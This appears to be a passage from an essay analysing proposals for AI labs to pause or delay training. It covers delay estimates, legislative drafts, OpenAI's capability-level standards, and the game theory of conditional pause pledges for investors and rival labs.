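Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their model comes from Lifland's organization, so their estimate isn't independent confirmation. They say the delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

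These numbers disappoint people who want a long slowdown, but they make the rule easier for investors to believe in. If all profits slipped by 126 days, their present value would fall by about 3.8%, so a lab would have less to gain by breaking this rule than by breaking a long halt. The main loophole may be the word "significantly". A lab could make many small improvements and claim that none was large enough to start the clock.

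Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor in Congress for this speed limit. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted privately was much narrower. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Investors therefore have some reason to expect any law Congress passes to be weaker than the one in the essay.

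OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for shared safety standards. According to UA.News, OpenAI worries that careful companies will lose out to reckless ones. Labs would have to show that they could manage the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs calculate this measure differently, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's statement also doesn't include a numerical limit or an enforcer, so investors could not tell from it when OpenAI would have to stop.

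### A promise that may never come due

Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional offer in June "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. On this view, Anthropic could appear willing to pause without losing any training time. The 2023 open letter gives this view some support. The Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei gives a different reason, that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

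In a stag hunt, though, where each lab is willing to stop but fears being the only one, a conditional pledge can help start an agreement. A lab can pledge to stop if others do without giving up anything. Once several labs have pledged, governments and investors can see which have not and press them to join. A lab that pauses alone, by contrast, risks a 20% loss before it knows whether any others will follow.

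A pledge to pause may not be convincing on its own. In the table above, a lab that secretly plans to race still does better if its rival pauses, so it has reason to make the same pledge as a lab that means to pause. A lab can make its offer more credible by accepting checks before its rivals do. Anthropic did this when it gave METR's evaluators access, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

A less demanding condition would also make a pledge more likely to take effect. Suppose each of five labs independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to pause. There is only a 33% chance that all five will agree, but a 74% chance that at least four will. Labs that pledged to stop once four had agreed would pause more often, but one rival would sometimes continue development, and investors would care a great deal about which one.

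It isn't clear that Anthropic's offer still stands. In November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would oppose even that, Anthropic's rivals have little reason to treat its June pledge as an offer of a long pause.
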